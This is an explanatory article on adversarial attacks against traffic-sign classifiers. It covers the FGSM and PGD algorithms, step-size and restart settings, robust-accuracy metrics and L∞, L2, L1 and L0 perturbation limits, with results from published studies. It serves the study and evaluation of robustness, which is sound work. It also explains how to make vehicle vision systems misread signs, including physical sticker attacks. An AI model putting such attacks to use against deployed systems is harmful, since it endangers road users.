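# Projected gradient descent attacks on traffic-sign classifiers and the norm limits on their perturbations

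## Traffic-sign classifiers and the white-box attacker

A traffic-sign classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a small picture of a road sign and outputs the type of sign. Such networks do very well on ordinary photographs but can do very badly on altered ones. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, although its true label has not changed. For example, a network might label an altered stop sign as a speed limit when any driver would still read it as a stop sign. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, credit Szegedy and colleagues (2013) with first demonstrating that tiny changes to an image can make a deep network misclassify it.

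Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way of searching for adversarial examples when the attacker can look inside the model. It changes the pixels in many small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Researchers report the model's accuracy on the altered images as a measure of its robustness. How to interpret that figure depends on details such as the images used, the network, what the attacker knew and how the experimenters counted the results.

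### From a street scene to a list of probabilities

A car's camera records a whole street, and the sign may fill a few dozen pixels of it. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), splits the job into detection, which locates the sign in the scene, and classification, which assigns a type to the detected region. The two tasks need different data. Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* has 900 full scenes with zero to six signs in each, while the same institute's classification set has one sign per picture, with a narrow border around it.

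Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, considered classification "largely solved" by then, but detection not quite solved. They meant unaltered images. Most gradient attacks on sign models target the classifier and so assume a good crop of the sign. Even Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), who put stickers on real signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, controlled the cropping of each photograph by hand in their main tests.

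The network that Tadessa and colleagues trained on American signs is a convenient one to walk through. A picture enters as 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, 49,152 numbers in all. Three convolutional layers, which are banks of small filters that slide over the image, pick out edges and textures first and larger patterns later. Two further layers combine the results into 47 raw scores z₁ to z₄₇, one for each type of sign. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

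pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is, and that number is the loss. Tadessa and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual choice for this kind of task. For an image x with true label y and a network with weights θ, it is

J(θ, x, y) = −log p_y

where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. If p_y is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it has climbed to 4.6. How the network spreads the remaining probability over the wrong classes makes no difference.

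Training a network involves computing the gradient of the loss J with respect to the weights, meaning the rate at which J changes as each weight changes, and then adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The computation starts at the output scores, where the derivative is pₖ − 1 for the true class and pₖ for every other class, and uses the chain rule to work back through the layers. Applying the chain rule once more at the first layer gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. This is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ. It has the same shape as the image, and a positive entry means that raising that colour value slightly would raise the loss.

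The attacker computes gradients as in training, but uses them to change the image so that the loss increases. A made-up example shows why small changes can be enough. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1 and the loss has a slope of 0.05, up or down, in each one. Shifting every value by 0.01 in its harmful direction raises the loss by about 1.5, as long as the slopes stay the same. That would lower the probability of the true class from 0.9 to about 0.19.

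### German signs and Californian signs

Most of the experiments use one of two datasets. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the larger one, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The team drove around Germany in daylight and recorded about ten hours of video, which gave them 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs. They discarded short sequences and rare classes and kept 30 evenly spaced images from each pass of a sign, which left 51,840 images in 43 classes. The signs range from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels, and experimenters commonly resize the images to 32 × 32.

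*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) lists 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images for GTSRB, with over 2,000 samples in some classes and only about 200 in others. At 30 pictures per sign, the test set covers only about 420 physical signs. In the original competition, the winning group of networks scored 99.46%, against 98.84% for the average human tester, and a single right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the networks' errors. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two models can therefore result from one poorly lit sign.

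The American set, UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, is named after the university's Laboratory for Intelligent and Safe Automobiles. It has 7,855 annotated signs of 47 types on 6,610 video frames, and the smallest sign measures 6 × 6 pixels. The counts by type, listed in the thesis behind the dataset, *Traffic sign*, are very uneven, with 1,821 stop signs and two signs for a 55 mph limit. Stop, pedestrian-crossing and signal-ahead signs together make up 49% of the annotations. A classifier that labelled every picture "stop" would be right 23% of the time, which matters when a paper gives one overall accuracy for LISA. According to the thesis, much of the data is greyscale because the laboratory's newest car had greyscale cameras.

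Opinions differ on how realistic LISA is. Tadessa and colleagues value its variation in lighting and weather, but Møgelmose and colleagues recommend other datasets for studying bad weather, since most of LISA's footage shows Californian sunshine. Møgelmose and colleagues are probably the better judges, because two of them helped create the dataset. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) adds that GTSRB covers only Germany and LISA only San Diego, and offers a balanced set of Canadian and U.S. signs with 1,000 training images in each of 40 classes. An earlier remedy, in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), was to pool LISA with GTSRB.

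The more common remedy is to drop the rare classes, but studies keep different images, so two results reported on "16-class LISA" can come from different data. Eykholt and colleagues kept the 17 most common types. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) keeps the 16 "best quality" types, with 4,657 images for training and validation together. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, also used 16 classes, but with 6,834 images, which is exactly the thesis's total for the 16 most common types if speed-limit signs with unreadable numbers are left out.

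GTSRB keeps all the pictures of one physical sign in either the training set or the test set. LISA also has up to 30 frames from each pass of a sign, but its bundled splitting tool assigns annotations at random, so near-duplicates of training images can end up in the test set. This may partly explain why some clean accuracies on LISA are so close to 100%.

### LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN

Eykholt and colleagues built and released two classifiers for their sticker experiments, and other researchers have since reused them. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. GTSRB-CNN is a multi-scale network whose final layers receive output from both the early and late filters. The team had no German stop signs for their physical tests, so they trained GTSRB-CNN on a version of GTSRB in which American stop signs from LISA replaced the German ones.

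People often describe both baselines as small networks, which is true of only one of them. Pavlitska and colleagues counted about 0.74 million parameters in LISA-CNN and 16.6 million in GTSRB-CNN. The second figure is larger than the 11.2 million of ResNet18, a widely used general-purpose image network. Retraining has also changed the baselines a good deal:

| Network | Trained by | Data | Accuracy on clean images |
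|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Eykholt and colleagues | LISA, 17 classes | 91% |
| LISA-CNN | *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* | LISA, 16 classes | 98.69% (validation set) |
| LISA-CNN | Pavlitska and colleagues | LISA, 16 classes | 99.71% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Eykholt and colleagues | GTSRB with U.S. stop signs | 95.7% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Pavlitska and colleagues | GTSRB | 98.91% |
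| Own three-layer design | Tadessa and colleagues | LISA, 47 classes | 84.93% |

Researchers have continued to test on these two networks. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses LISA-CNN alone, on the grounds that it is the most common model for the task and that the ideas should carry over to others. Pavlitska and colleagues have some evidence that results may not carry over. They trained the standard sign networks and five general-purpose ones on both datasets, and attacked them all with perturbations confined to part of a stop sign or a 30 speed-limit sign. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool, and the general-purpose networks were mostly much harder. These tests covered only two signs and one family of attacks, so they don't establish how the same networks would fare against PGD on whole images. But they suggest that a large drop in LISA-CNN's accuracy could easily overstate how fragile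 sign classifiers are in general.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. But black-box attackers can still use gradient-based attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues' survey describes how Papernot and colleagues attacked a GTSRB classifier while observing only its predicted labels. They trained a substitute network on those labels and used its gradients to compute adversarial examples, which also fooled the original classifier.

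An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign is unlikely to have the weights of a carmaker's classifier. Eykholt and colleagues assume full access anyway, because an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of the model by reverse engineering a vehicle, and because anyone building defences has to know what a powerful adversary can do. Full access also makes a failed attack easier to interpret. If an attacker without the weights fails, the model may be robust or the attacker may have known too little, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Giving the attacker full access rules out the second explanation, though the attacker may still have used that access badly.

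Attackers also differ in what they count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label y\*, which is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. In one test, Eykholt and colleagues printed an altered right-turn sign, photographed it from 15 positions and aimed for the label "stop". The classifier labeled 11 of the photographs "stop" and the other four as yield or added-lane signs, so the targeted success rate was 73% and the untargeted rate would have been 100%.

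Papers report such results in two main ways. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker's aim is met, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which images were counted. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly before an untargeted attack, and 27 of those correctly afterward. Its robust accuracy is 27%, while the attack success rate is 70% if only the 90 images are counted and 73% if all 100 are.

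- Robust accuracy is 27 out of 100, or 27%.
- The attack success rate among images that were right to begin with is 63 out of 90, or 70%.
- Counting every wrong answer among all 100 images gives 73%.

The last figure includes ten mistakes that the model would have made without the attack. By that method, an "attack" that changed no pixels would have a success rate of 10%. Eykholt and colleagues avoid this by counting only images whose clean versions the model classifies correctly. Pavlitska and colleagues divide targeted successes by all the adversarial examples they generated. They point out that a model with a targeted success rate of zero could still have zero accuracy, since it might assign a wrong label other than the target every time. The choice of measure hardly matters for a network with 99.7% clean accuracy, but it matters quite a lot for one with 85%.

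### The problem the attacker is solving

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. An untargeted white-box attack then tries to

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where S is the set of perturbations that the evaluator permits. Usually S is a norm ball, which contains every perturbation whose size, by some chosen measure, does not exceed a budget ε. The altered pixels also have to remain valid colour values. For a targeted attack one minimises J(θ, x + δ, y\*) instead, which pushes the probability of the chosen wrong label up.

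Instead of fixing S in advance, Eykholt and colleagues added the size of the perturbation to the quantity being minimised, as a penalty with an adjustable weight, so the search determined the size. This suits an attacker who wants one inconspicuous sticker. A fixed set works better for comparing models, because every model is then tested against the same permitted changes.

There is no simple way to find the maximum loss, because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks and following the gradient uphill may not lead to the highest one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step and PGD takes many, but each returns a permitted δ whose loss may fall short of the maximum. If that δ changes the label, the model has failed on that image, but if it doesn't, a better search might still find one that does. The robust accuracy in a paper is therefore an upper limit on the share of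 images that would withstand every perturbation in S, and a weaker search on the same weights can raise the reported figure.

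## From one gradient step to projected gradient descent

Random changes rarely raise the loss much. In the earlier example of a picture with 3,072 values, moving each value by 0.01 in its harmful direction raised the loss by about 1.5. If each direction were chosen by coin flip instead, the loss would typically change by about 0.03, and half the time it would fall. The input gradient gives the attacker all 3,072 harmful directions in one computation. FGSM computes this gradient once, while PGD recomputes it after every small step.

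### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed FGSM as a cheap way to produce adversarial examples. Their budget is a simple one: no pixel value may change by more than ε. (In the language of norms, ε limits the maximum norm of δ, also written L∞.) Instead of maximising the loss itself under this limit, they maximised its linear approximation around the original image:

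J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Here gᵢ is the i-th entry of the input gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, and the sum has a separate term for each pixel value, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Putting all the choices together gives

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

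and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. A pixel value with a slope of 0.001 moves just as far as one with a slope of 10, because under this budget moving one value leaves no less room for the others. An implementation also has to clip the result to valid colour values.

For a two-class linear classifier, this step is the best possible one. Such a classifier computes a score s = w·x + b and chooses a class by the sign of s. If the true label y is 1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)), which always rises as ys falls. Because ys is linear in the pixels, its lowest value within the budget is y(w·x + b) − ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|, which FGSM reaches exactly. With three or more classes, FGSM is not guaranteed to find the highest loss even if every score is linear, because the loss depends on several scores and the best direction can change as the pixels change.

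Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. They attribute this to small changes adding up. If the weights have an average size of m and there are n pixels, the score changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels although no single pixel changes by more than ε.

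They argued that deep networks share this weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The same attack gave a deeper MNIST network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network reached an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. Preprocessing had left the CIFAR-10 pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not a tenth of the usual pixel range.

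These results show that the networks are linear enough for one gradient step to cause many classification errors, but other perturbations within the same norm limit could cause more.

### Where one step goes wrong

The gradient describes the slope at the starting point only. Consider an "image" with just two values, a and b, which both start at 0 and may each move by up to 1. Let the loss be

L = a − 2.5a² + 0.5b

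The slope of the loss is 1 − 5a in a and 0.5 in b. Both are positive at the start, so FGSM moves both values by the whole budget, to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.5 there, but the actual loss is 1 − 2.5 + 0.5 = −1.0, below the starting loss of 0. The slope in a falls to zero at a = 0.2 and is negative beyond that, so moving a all the way to 1 lowered the loss.

Now take steps of 0.2, and recompute the slopes after each one:

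| Step | a | b | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.0 (1.2 before projection) | 0.6 |

After the first step, the slope in a is zero, so a stays at 0.2. The slope in b remains positive, and b reaches its limit of 1 in five steps. From the sixth step on, each step moves b to 1.2 and the projection returns it to 1. The resulting loss, 0.6, is the highest within the budget.

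Something similar seems to happen in real networks. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a model's accuracy against a perfect attack cannot rise as ε grows. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM against Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. Even the smallest budgets halved its accuracy, which then hardly changed until ε reached 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

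*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), a second paper by the same three authors, tests a one-step attack that aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The network's accuracy even rose with the larger ε, from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. The model was the same in both tests, so the 2.3-point increase can only reflect a worse search by the attack.

Adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples, can make a one-step test overstate the network's robustness much more. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on examples from the one-step attack, and its accuracy under that attack at ε = 16 rose to 73.9%. Its accuracy was 1.5% under the same attack repeated in small steps.

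Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM images sometimes classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable pattern, which the network can learn to recognise. True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget. If a table shows higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, the attack has failed to find the worst case within that budget.

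### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues' *Adversarial examples in the physical world* also introduced the basic iterative method, which is FGSM with a smaller step, repeated. With x as the clean image, α as the step size and T as the number of steps, it works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image: x₀ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image: g = ∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y).
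3. Move every pixel value by α along the sign of its gradient: u = xₜ + α · sign(g).
4. Clip every value so that it stays within ε of the original and within the valid range: xₜ₊₁ = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, u)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are done, and output the last image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimising a function under constraints. The attack climbs the loss, but climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative, hence the name. Their version begins at a random point:

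1. Draw every entry of δ₀ at random, uniformly between −ε and ε. Set x₀ = x + δ₀ and clip it to valid pixel values.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image: g = ∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y).
3. Move to u = xₜ + α · sign(g).
4. Project: replace u with the nearest image whose perturbation lies in the norm ball around x, and clip it to valid pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are done.
6. For R restarts, run steps 1 to 5 R times, and count the model as wrong on this image if any run ends in a wrong label.

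Under the maximum norm, projection finds the nearest permitted image by moving each out-of-range pixel value back to its nearest limit. The basic iterative method clips values in the same way, so the only real difference between the two attacks is that projected gradient descent starts from a random point. Other norms need a different projection and usually a different kind of step.

A random start can move the attack away from a point where the gradient is useless. If the loss were L = a², for instance, with the clean image at a = 0, the slope there would be zero and an attack starting from the clean image would never move, although the loss rises on both sides. A random start also makes it worthwhile to repeat the attack, because runs that all start from the clean image will normally return the same answer.

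Papers don't always use the name "PGD" consistently. In the code that Mądry's group published with *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest to attack one of their models, users can switch off the random start. Unless a paper gives this setting, "PGD" in its results table could therefore mean the algorithm with or without a random start.

The projection has to be onto the ball around the clean image x, not the current image xₜ. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, centre the ball on xₜ, probably by mistake, since the problem they set out to solve has it around x. Chan (2020), in the university slides *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, limits each step to η and clips only to valid pixel values. Code that followed either formula literally could move a pixel a little further at every step. After enough steps, the total change would be well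 over the stated budget, and the model would look weaker than it is.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Without access to the model, a reader can check whether an attack is able to use its full budget. If the attack starts from the clean image, T steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Tα, so any budget above Tα goes unused. Ten steps of 1/255 with a nominal budget of 16/255 therefore test the model only up to 10/255. If an experimenter keeps those ten steps and raises ε further, the accuracy curve will go flat at 10/255, and a reader could easily mistake the flat part for robustness.

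In the two-value example, ten steps of 0.05 would take b only to 0.5, leaving half of its budget unused. The loss would end at 0.35 instead of 0.6.

Kurakin and colleagues avoided this by tying the number of steps to the budget. They set α = 1 on the 0–255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule to let the image reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable. It leaves few steps to spare, since a pixel that moves the wrong way once ends up 2α short of its maximum reach.

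A random start may place a pixel at one edge of its range when it needs to reach the other, a distance of 2ε. For some of their tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. These steps total 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the whole range and still allow some movement along the boundary.

Their main settings allowed less movement relative to ε. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel could move at most 0.4, while crossing the full allowed range takes 0.6. The attack they used for training on CIFAR-10 took 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, so a pixel could move at most 14, while a full crossing takes 16. Most pixels don't start at the wrong edge, so this may weaken the attack only slightly, but it is one possible reason why longer runs did better.

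Making α large can cause the attack to overshoot the peak repeatedly. With α = 0.5 in the two-value example, a alternates forever between 0 and 0.5, on either side of the peak at 0.2. The loss alternates between 0.5 and 0.375 and never reaches 0.6, and the reported result depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd. Keeping the best image found so far instead of the last one removes this dependence, but the attack still doesn't reach the peak. If α is 2ε or more, every pixel with a nonzero gradient lands on one of its two limits at every step, so the attack never tries the values between them. Later refinements such as APGD adjust the step size during the run.

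Restarts help with images on which the attack succeeds only some of the time. If each run independently has a 5% chance of fooling the model on a certain image, the image will nearly always be counted as robust after one run, but 20 runs have a 64% chance of finding the error. Since an image has to survive every run, adding runs can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it.

### What the extra gradients buy

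In 2017 Mądry and colleagues compared three ways of training the same wide network on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale:

| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network has by far the highest FGSM accuracy of the three, but it is the only one that PGD fooled on essentially every image. Its FGSM accuracy is also higher than its clean accuracy, as happens with label leaking. The third network's accuracy is only about ten points lower under PGD than under FGSM. Because the gap between the two attacks varies so much with the training method, no fixed correction can turn an FGSM result into an estimate of a PGD result. However, Mądry and colleagues noted that at small ε the loss is often close to linear, and FGSM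 then finds much the same examples as PGD.

They also varied how much computation the attack used on networks trained with PGD examples. The table below gives this as the number of input gradients computed per image. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For PGD, the number of gradients is the number of steps per run times the number of runs.

| Dataset and budget | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
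|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
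| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On MNIST, the model misclassified 4.4% of images under FGSM and 10.7% under the heaviest attack. Accuracy was still falling at 2,000 gradients per image, so 89.3% may not be the lowest it could go. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because other settings didn't reduce accuracy significantly further.

The extra computation is rarely a good reason to evaluate a model with FGSM alone. On the 12,630 test images of GTSRB, FGSM needs one gradient per image, while PGD with 20 runs of 100 steps needs about 25 million gradients in total. On a computer that computes 10,000 gradients a second for a small sign classifier, FGSM takes about a second and PGD takes about 42 minutes. An evaluator can save time by dropping each image as soon as one run fools the model.

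During training, the attack has to run again for every batch of images, so seven-step PGD adds seven gradient computations to each update. Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative examples on ImageNet and gained nothing from the considerable extra computation, whereas Mądry and colleagues succeeded on smaller images. Because multi-step training takes so much computation, researchers still study one-step training. You and Lee describe its recurring problem, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network remains accurate against the one-step attack while its accuracy against PGD collapses. Research on training with less computation therefore still needs a multi-step attack for the final test.

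### The restart experiment and the "first-order" claim

The loss has many peaks, so separate runs of PGD could end at very different values. To test this, Mądry and colleagues first ran PGD 20 times from random points around the same image and plotted the loss at each step. The loss rose in a similar way in each run and levelled off after a few steps.

They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on PGD examples. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow cluster with no outliers, and they were much lower for the networks trained on PGD examples.

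The runs found more than one peak in the loss. The final images were about as far from each other as random points in the ball would be, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, which an FGSM step would never do.

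Because the loss has many separate peaks of similar height, an attacker who can find only one of them does about as well as one who finds the highest. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, "first-order" meaning that it uses first derivatives. The idea spread quickly, and Chan's 2020 slides call PGD the "strongest first order attack, so far".

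The experiment is good evidence that PGD gives repeatable results, but weaker evidence that those results are close to the maximum. If a much higher but very narrow peak attracted one start in a million, 100,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that such peaks might exist. In the slides for a talk, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, they listed as a "key caveat" that they had checked the reliability of their attacks only from the first-order perspective.

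The starting points were also less varied than one might expect from their number. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) measured the average distance between a robust CIFAR-10 network's outputs at different starting points. The distance was 0.38 for points drawn uniformly from the ball, and 6.41 for points that had first been moved two gradient steps in a randomly chosen output direction. So 100,000 uniform starts may all produce nearly the same initial outputs.

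Later attacks independently support the conjecture fairly well. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry's group published the weights of a robust MNIST model and ranked attacks on it until 2022. The model's accuracy was 96.36% under FGSM, 92.52% under a single run of 100-step PGD, and 89.62% under 50 runs. The best submitted attack, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%, and PGD with the more varied starting points lowered it to 88.13%. In nearly four years, other researchers thus got accuracy only 1.6 points below the 50-run result, a smaller drop than the 2.9 points from running plain PGD 50 times instead of once.

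Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. The original paper reported 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, reduced the accuracy of the group's public model to 44.03% by changing the function that PGD maximises. RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, lists the same model at 44.04%. Defences have since improved by far more than the gap between these figures, and the top model on the leaderboard now keeps 73.71% accuracy.

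Both of these models were trained with PGD, however, and PGD can be a much weaker attack on other models. One reason is the choice of objective. On the ImageNet network trained with one-step examples, Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method left an accuracy of 23.2% at ε = 16. Their iterative attack towards the least likely class left 1.5% with the same budget, step size and number of steps. Both attacks are first-order, but they follow the gradients of different quantities, and at least 21.7 percentage points of the accuracy left by the first attack did not reflect robustness.

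An attacker also doesn't need gradients. When Mądry and colleagues tested their own MNIST model with perturbations limited by Euclidean length instead of the largest pixel change, PGD found hardly any adversarial examples, even at budgets large enough to change which digit a person would see. An attack that used only the model's decisions showed that the model was much more fragile. They suspected gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help the attack find them. The model's first layer had learned to apply sharp thresholds to the pixels, which could leave PGD without a useful gradient.

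## Norm balls and what each one allows

Robust accuracy is measured against one set of permitted changes, and a norm ball of another shape contains different changes. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model could therefore be robust under one limit and fragile under another.

### Four measures of a perturbation

For a 32 × 32 colour image, the perturbation δ has n = 3,072 entries δᵢ. Four measures of its size are in common use:

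- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.
- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero.

On a picture of a stop sign, an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every value a little, in the background as well as on the sign. L2 and L1 limits cap a total that the attacker can divide freely, so a faint change over the whole picture and a strong change in one letter may both fit. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, point out that L0 limits how many pixels change but not by how much. With an L0 limit of ten pixels, an attacker could turn ten red pixels white but could not change any others. Anyone stating an L0 limit should specify whether it counts whole pixels or separate colour values, since each pixel has three.

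Shuffling the entries of δ leaves all four measures unchanged, so a compact patch has the same size as the same changes scattered over the picture. The measures also don't determine whether people would see the change.

L0 is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm but doesn't change the number of values it alters. The set of perturbations L0 permits is also not convex, meaning that a straight line between two permitted points can leave the set. For example, if the limit is ten changed values, one permitted perturbation can change ten values and another can change ten different ones, but the point halfway between them changes twenty. The L∞, L2 and L1 balls are all convex.

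### Steps and projections

PGD needs two operations for each measure: a step that raises the loss as fast as possible for its size, and a projection back to the nearest permitted point. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give both for the three true norms. With g for the input gradient and α for the step size, they are:

- **L∞:** Move every value by α along the sign of its slope and project by clipping, as in the earlier description of PGD.
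- **L2:** Move by α · g / ‖g‖₂, so that each value moves in proportion to its slope. If δ is longer than ε, project by multiplying all of it by ε / ‖δ‖₂.
- **L1:** Move only the value with the steepest slope, by α. Project by soft-thresholding, which subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every entry and sets an entry to zero if λ exceeds its size. The right λ makes the remaining sizes add up to ε.

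For L0, the projection keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The table applies these rules to an image with three values. It uses (6, −3, 2) as a gradient and, in the last column, as a perturbation outside the permitted set.

| Measure | Step of size α | Predicted rise in loss | Limit | Result of projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (α, −α, α) | 11α | 3 | (3, −3, 2) |
| L2 | (6α/7, −3α/7, 2α/7) | 7α | 3.5 | (3, −1.5, 1) |
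| L1 | (α, 0, 0) | 6α | 5 | (4, −1, 0) |
| L0 | depends on the pixel range | – | 2 values | (6, −3, 0) |

In the L1 row, λ is 2. The sizes 6, 3 and 2 become 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 5.

The L1 step is slow because it changes one value per gradient computation. Maini and colleagues instead change between 5 and 20 values at a time, choosing the number at random and dividing the step equally among them. They also skip any value already at the end of the pixel range, because otherwise the attack could keep selecting the same value and make no progress.

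*Mind the box* (2021) shows that the pixel range changes the steepest L1 step. Once the value with the steepest slope reaches black or full brightness, the rest of the step should go to the value with the next steepest slope, and so on. The number of values that change therefore depends on both the gradient and the image. The projection should also account for the pixel range, because soft-thresholding first and clipping to valid colours afterwards can leave part of the budget unused.

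A weak L1 attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L1 PGD, and it kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack with a budget of 12. When they added other attacks limited to the same L1 ball, its accuracy fell to 7.9%, so the first figure overstated its robustness by at least 61 percentage points.

L0 is harder still. It puts no limit on the size of a change, so the best step depends on how far each value can move before it reaches the end of the pixel range. According to *Sparse-PGD* (2024), plain PGD with an L0 projection tends to get trapped in local maxima. This can happen because each projection sets all but k entries to zero, and a small step then makes the other entries only slightly larger than zero. The next projection keeps the same k entries and discards the new ones, even if some of them would eventually have done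 more damage. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) projects onto the L0 limit and the pixel limits together, which at least avoids using any of the k places on values with no room to move.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no entry of δ can exceed 1 in size, so changing k values gives an L1 norm of at most k. A model that withstands every perturbation with an L1 norm of at most 12 therefore withstands every change to 12 values. The reverse doesn't hold, because a perturbation with an L1 norm of 12 may change thousands of values slightly.

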